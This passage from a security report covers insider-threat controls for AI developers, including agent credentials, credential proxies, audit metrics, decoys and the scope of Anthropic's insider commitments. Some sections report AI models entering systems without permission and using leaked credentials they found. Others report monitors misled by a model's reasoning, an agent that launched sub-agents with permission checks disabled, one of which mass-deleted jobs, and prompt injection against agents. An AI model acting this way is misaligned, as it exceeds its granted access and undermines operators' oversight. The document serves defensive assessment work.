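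A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor ends the test and alerts a person.

Anthropic has resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations under these rules and follows them internally. The rules address the mistake that caused the incidents, and the most valuable one is probably checking the configuration every time. But they are mainly about containing the model, and don't set an expiry date for a tester's API key or cover how the tester should vet and remove its own staff, so a company still needs the controls in RUSI's paper.

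### Giving an AI agent its own identity

Companies also use AI agents to do operators' work, such as reading logs or finding the process that has stalled a training run. The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's account. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, and the audit log doesn't show which of them took each action.

With delegated identity, the agent has its own account, and its token for each task records both the agent and the person it is acting for. IANS's *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026) recommends treating agents as privileged identities, each with short-lived credentials and only the permissions it needs. It also advises organisations to keep a continuous inventory of what each agent can access. Anthropic's security effort this year reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing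 access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

An agent's grant should be narrower than the engineer's. If *H* is the set of actions that the engineer's grant allows and *T* is the set that the task needs, the agent should receive

*A* = *H* ∩ *T*,

meaning only the actions in both sets. Suppose the engineer may inspect and restart processes on nodes 400 to 419 until 13:00, and asks an agent to find the stalled process on node 412. The agent gets permission to inspect processes on that node for 20 minutes. If the engineer starts it at 12:50, its permission ends at 13:00, because it can't outlast the engineer's. If the agent starts a second agent to help, that one can receive at most *A*.

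An AI agent shouldn't define its own permissions, because it may ask for everything it might need. The engineer using the agent can choose from a few prepared roles, such as "inspect one node", and request a new role when none fits. The approval service should also count an agent and its engineer as one person. Otherwise, an engineer could meet a two-person rule by having an agent give the second approval.

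A time limit restrains an agent less than it does a person. In the earlier example, an engineer types about 500 commands in a four-hour session. An agent that issues one command a second could issue 14,400 in that time. An agent's grant should therefore limit how long it has access, how many actions it can take and how much data it can read.

### Keeping the credential out of the agent's context

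An agent's context is the text its model can read while working, including instructions, earlier steps and tool output. A credential in the context can end up in a command, an error report or a message to another agent. The organisation usually saves the whole exchange as a transcript, which puts the credential in the log store too. If another company hosts the model, that company also receives the credential.

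The remedy is a proxy that adds the credential after the request has left the agent's sandbox, much as a session broker does with credential injection. For one request to read a log file, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends the request without a credential.
2. The proxy identifies the agent from its sandbox's connection, using an identity that the sandbox can't transfer to another machine.
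3. The proxy checks whether the agent's grant covers this file and this action, and whether the engineer's grant is still in force.
4. It obtains a short-lived credential from the vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the log store.
5. It removes any credential from the reply before passing the reply to the agent.
6. It records the agent, the engineer, the request and the decision, but not the credential.

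Anthropic applies the same idea to a single connection by requiring testers to keep API keys outside the sandbox. A training organisation needs to do this for every system its agents can reach. That takes more work because the proxy must parse each system's requests well enough to distinguish reading from deleting.

The fifth step guards against error messages that repeat the whole request, like the one from the failed upload described earlier. Redaction is easier for the proxy than for a general filter because the proxy can search for the exact credential it added, but it can't reliably remove other secrets in the file.

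The proxy prevents the agent from revealing the credential but not from misusing it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a training log. An agent that follows those instructions still can't send the attacker the credential, but it can make any request that its grant allows, and the proxy will add the credential each time. The narrow grant therefore matters more than the proxy. An agent that reads logs from outside the company shouldn't also have permission to change anything on the cluster.

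### Credentials that agents find for themselves

The proxy controls only the credentials that an organisation intends its agents to use. In several incidents this year, Anthropic's models entered systems without permission, and in one of them a model used leaked credentials it had found to reach a company's database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as reckless pursuit of the assigned task and reports no sign that the models had goals of their own. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, an agent repairing a node may find an old administrator key in a configuration file and use it to complete the repair.

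Telling the agent not to use keys it finds is worthwhile but not enough. The organisation should also remove stored keys from the nodes where agents work. It should configure the vault, the checkpoint store and other important systems to accept agents' requests only through the proxy, so that a key the agent finds won't work from inside its sandbox. An easy way to find out whether an agent uses keys nobody gave it is to plant a decoy key that opens nothing and sets off an alarm when anyone tries it.

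The organisation may otherwise find out very late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three cases in July. US congressman Greg Casar then pressed the company for details and noted from its reply that the earliest case dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months (Casar, 2026). Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

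Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an even earlier case from January, which the company found in August. A broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The evidence had been in the company's files all along, but Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

Because of this delay, the 90 days suggested earlier for keeping recordings of human sessions would have been too short to investigate the January case, so agents' transcripts should probably be kept for at least a year. The live monitor also needs to check an agent's actions, including which credentials it uses, as well as its explanation. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the most worrying of the first three incidents because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems under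 attack as simulated.

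## Judging whether the controls work

An organisation can install every control described so far and still have one old account that bypasses them all. Assessors, such as internal auditors, customers or regulators, should therefore ask for measurements and test results as well as a list of controls.

### Measures to ask for

An organisation that runs an approval service and a session broker already has most of the data for these measures:

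| Measure | What to count | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access to weights | People and service accounts that could read a checkpoint now, without a new approval | The number is rising, or nobody can produce it |
| Eligible operators | People who could get access to the weights by requesting it | Many haven't requested it in six months |
| Grant length | The median, the longest tenth, and the time operators really used | Grants last much longer than the work |
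| Requests refused | Requests that approvers refused or narrowed, as a share of those a person decided | Almost none for months |
| Overruns | Sessions and background programs still running after the grant ended | Any |
| Time to revoke | Time from the order to revoke until the last route stops working | Longer than it takes to copy the weights |
| Unreviewed emergencies | Emergency logins with no completed review after a week | Any |
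| Unrecorded sessions | Privileged logins on the target machines that have no recording | Any, apart from reviewed emergencies |

Standing access is easy to undercount because the official list usually covers only people who get in by the main route. Suppose the list for the checkpoint store has 12 names, but another five people administer the backups, four can change the approval rules on their own, and nine service accounts can read checkpoints, which brings the true number to 30. The assessor should start from the checkpoint and trace every account that could reach it.

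The median grant duration can hide the dangerous grants. If 90 grants last one hour and ten last 24 hours, the median is one hour, but the ten long grants account for 240 of the 330 hours of access, or 73%.

A low refusal rate is harder to interpret. It may mean that approvers have stopped reading, or that software rejects the bad requests before a person sees them. Setting a target for refusals would only encourage approvers to turn down legitimate requests. The better check is to file fake requests that approvers should refuse, as suggested earlier, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of how many they miss. A team that misses 14% of bad requests still has a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a test, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

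### Slow detection and missing records

Time to revoke can look excellent even when an organisation is bad at noticing misuse. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is probably the Mythos Preview case from the previous section, because the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match. If so, Anthropic has published an account of it in its August 2026 Risk Report.

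Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Even instant revocation would have shortened that period by less than 0.5%, so an assessor should record the time to notice separately from the time to revoke.

Ninety minutes is quick for an API key but could be far too slow for weights. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy a two-terabyte checkpoint three times in that time. If transfers were capped at 0.5 megabits per second, they would get about 340 megabytes, or 0.02% of the checkpoint.

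A complete lack of alerts can also be a bad sign. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's summary of Anthropic's report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Because a dashboard looks the same whether an alert is broken or just hasn't been triggered, the assessor should have someone set off each important alert on purpose.

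Monitoring coverage matters for the same reason. rud.is also describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

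Monitoring may check only a sample of activity. Anthropic's monitors cover all of some kinds of internal AI traffic, but only 0.2% of one broad category. If that 0.2% is chosen at random, someone would have to make about 350 suspicious requests before the monitors had an even chance of checking at least one.

### Revoking a live session

The ten-minute test described earlier checks what happens when a grant expires. An assessor should also have the security team revoke a grant early and without warning, as it would if it suspected an intruder.

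The tester opens a session on a spare node, starts a slow copy of a dummy file in the background, opens a second connection through the first and obtains a cloud storage token. The security team then revokes the grant, and the tester notes when each route stops working. An invented result might look like this:

| Route | Stopped working after |
|---|---|
| Command line | 4 seconds |
| Second connection | 4 minutes |
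| Background copy | 11 minutes |
| Cloud storage token | 52 minutes |

The time to revoke in this exercise is 52 minutes, although the broker's dashboard may well show four seconds. The tester should repeat it with part of the broker cut off from its central service, because a revocation order may not reach that part.

### Planting decoys

An organisation can plant fake files as well as the decoy keys described earlier. In October 2024, Anthropic included fake model weights in a non-binding list of planned defences, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place, but didn't specify which.

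A fake checkpoint should have a believable name, size and location. Each decoy credential should be unique, so that an alert also shows where the intruder found it. The organisation has to exempt backup programs and secret scanners that read every file from the alarm, or the security team will learn to ignore it.

To test the decoy, someone outside the security team uses it at an inconvenient hour. The test measures the time until a person responds, which may be much longer than the time until software sends an email. An untouched decoy is weak evidence that no intruder is present, because a careful intruder may take only what they came for.

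### Sending out a harmless file

The tester creates a large file of random bytes and tries to send it to a server the organisation owns outside the cluster. Random data contains nothing sensitive and doesn't compress, so the number of bytes that arrive is a fair measure of how much got out.

The tester should try every route an operator could use, including the broker's file transfer, the backup service and an unapproved account with an approved storage provider. To test the total cap, the tester should open several connections at once. If the cap is 0.5 megabits per second, no more than 37.5 megabytes should arrive in ten minutes across all of them. If 750 megabytes arrive over 20 connections, the cap is being applied to each connection separately.

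The test should run on a path that carries no urgent work, and the tester should agree on a stopping point in advance. Even if the cap held, the tester should also check whether anyone noticed the attempt, because a security team would want to know about this kind of blocked transfer.

### Commissioning an insider exercise

In an insider exercise, a trusted tester starts with an ordinary staff account, a plausible repair ticket and a valid grant, then tries to get a fake checkpoint out of the organisation without anyone stopping them. Outside security testers, by contrast, often start with no access and try to break in.

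Only a few people should know about the exercise, and one of them must be able to halt it at any time. In a second round, the tester can have an accomplice among the approvers, and in a third, the tester can start from an engineer's compromised laptop. The report should record how far the tester got and when someone first noticed. After the organisation fixes the problems, the tester should try again.

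In 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate insider attacks. The closest published example tested AI monitoring rather than the protection of model weights. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. A three-week test by one person takes few resources compared with almost any of the controls in this field.

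### Checking records from the machine backwards

To find sessions that bypassed the approval service, the assessor samples logins from the nodes and the checkpoint store, then asks for the grant, approvals and recording that belong to each. Sampling approved requests and checking that each had two approvers would miss these sessions, because every approved request went through the service.

If 5% of logins have no valid grant, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The checkpoint store should have few enough logins for the assessor to check them all.

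### Who counts as an insider at Anthropic

An assessor also has to know which attackers the organisation is trying to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, the month the company first applied its ASL-3 security standard. The policy lists internal employees among the attackers the standard covers, but a footnote divides them into two groups.

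Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or "can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on permission, not skill. An expert hacker in the accounts department is a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request access to the checkpoint store is a sophisticated one. The engineer stays in that category after moving from standing access to just-in-time access. The standard's commitment on insiders therefore excludes everyone who could reach the weights through the kind of scheme this report describes.

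Anthropic's two-person rule for weight access still applied to these people, and the company said in the same month that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. But it no longer claimed that ASL-3 would hold against them. The previous version of the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change. ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thinks that danger requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model therefore add little to the risk. For models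 that automate AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

Anthropic's argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. Even if few people could steal the weights, one thief could publish them and give everyone an unguarded model. The argument works better for an employee who sells the weights to one buyer and wants to keep them exclusive.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the promise to stop organised cybercrime groups, which remained in scope. If such a group takes over the account of someone who can request weight access, the company needs many of the same defences as it would against a dishonest employee.

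### The dispute over data-centre staff

In late 2025, a critic argued online that Anthropic was violating its own policy. Anthropic had committed in the policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, but it ran its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have commercial reasons to want the model weights. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic thought such an attempt unlikely, but the policy made no exception for unlikely attacks.

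Anthropic's position depended partly on whether a data-centre provider's staff count as "insiders". The critic said ordinary readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors, between 50 and 100 of whom might have access to weight systems. Including everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would raise the number to two or three thousand.

An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change put this threat out of scope, and that "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. When questioned further, he said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. He believed that provider staff who had physical access but weren't authorised to access the weights were in scope,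 and that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security. A security executive at Anthropic said separately that ASL-3 protections applied in all its cloud environments.

The critic has the better argument about the wording. The footnote refers to access to systems, and a technician who can open the server has such access in some sense. The exclusion is very broad if it counts that technician as a sophisticated insider. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised to stop the technician and has to show that it can.

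Neither side settled the technical question of whether it can. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The review is useful independent evidence that the design protects against a dishonest Amazon administrator. It is weaker evidence of protection against a team that takes a machine apart, given the physical attacks described earlier, and it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft.

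An assessor can avoid this kind of argument by asking the organisation to name the groups it means, such as its own engineers, contractors, cloud administrators and data-centre technicians, and say how many people are in each.

### What the 2026 policy says about insiders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders, though the changelog still lists the earlier change about them. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

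Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, it also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Anthropic (2026) set a target date of January 1, 2027 for this logging and searching in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself.

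The recommendation for the industry is far more demanding. At the same level of capability, even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone, because a company that paused development to meet it might fall behind less careful competitors. But it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors already have strong protections and it doesn't.

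The 2026 policy describes the insider problem better but promises less about it. In practice, the old boundary seems to remain. rud.is reports that the August 2026 Risk Report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and that Anthropic believes no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

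### What developers disclose

Everything in the following table is self-reported:

| Company | What it has described | What an assessor still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-person approval for weights, temporary access, fewer accounts with standing access, outbound traffic blocked by default | How many accounts remain, how long grants last, which exceptions exist |
| OpenAI | AccessManager, multi-party approval for weight storage, expiring grants, regular access reviews | How long grants last, how often approvers refuse, whether every grant leaves a log |
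| Google DeepMind | Access only for those who need it and only while they need it, with a team that monitors its use | How many people have access, how fast the team can remove it |

Anthropic's May 2025 claim of more than 100 security controls is nearly useless for comparing companies, because one control may be a password rule and another an entire isolated network. Anthropic acknowledged in the full report that its first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

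Anthropic gave more detail about what changed in its statement of August 31, 2026. Besides cutting standing access, it said it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and widened its monitoring of activity on its machines. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams met their exit criteria by early summer.

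These are the right changes, but the statement has no figures for standing access, so it could describe a cut from 400 accounts to 390 or to 20. "Blocked by default" also allows exceptions, and a single exception is enough for a thief. An assessor should ask for the list of allowed destinations and try the harmless transfer described above.

The August Risk Report lists ten controls on model weights. According to rud.is, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Hourly re-authentication is a good sign, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Readers therefore can't tell which controls have important gaps, although it is reasonable not to publish a guide for attackers.

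Anthropic's roadmap gives a rough idea of how much work remains. The company aims to make "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks slow down work, and planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It had also added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

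### What outsiders can require

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should define which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop, and adopt measures to stop them, including limiting and regularly reviewing who can reach unreleased model weights. After the argument over Anthropic's footnote, a regulator should ask each company whether its definition of an insider includes people who can request temporary privileged access.

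California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, but lets them choose the controls. It also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the published framework, so a specific claim such as "all weight access expires within four hours" is more useful than a vague one.

What the auditor tests matters most in an audit, including one under Illinois's SB 315. An auditor can check that a company has a written rule about two approvers, or can sample logins and check whether two people approved each one. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its audit plans to include such sampling, along with regular attacks by expert testers. Version 3.4 provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its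 security worked.

Outside experts may also review the Risk Reports. Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report both covers a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research and contains redactions that prevent readers from judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request one at other times. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the Trust had not done so for the August report. A formal reviewer would see nearly everything, including the six hidden caveats, because Anthropic may redact the reviewer's copy only for legal reasons.

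Such a review can produce disagreement. METR read non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. That review covered the February report and wasn't an audit of access controls, but the same arrangement could work for auditing them. The reviewer would need the unredacted list of controls, a sample of login records and permission to run the live revocation test.

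A business customer can ask for some of this in a contract. Few customers could persuade an AI company to let them test its weight storage, but they can ask for a letter from an independent auditor. The letter would give the date of the last insider exercise, state how many overruns were found in the sample and whether the company has fixed them, and reveal little that would help a thief.
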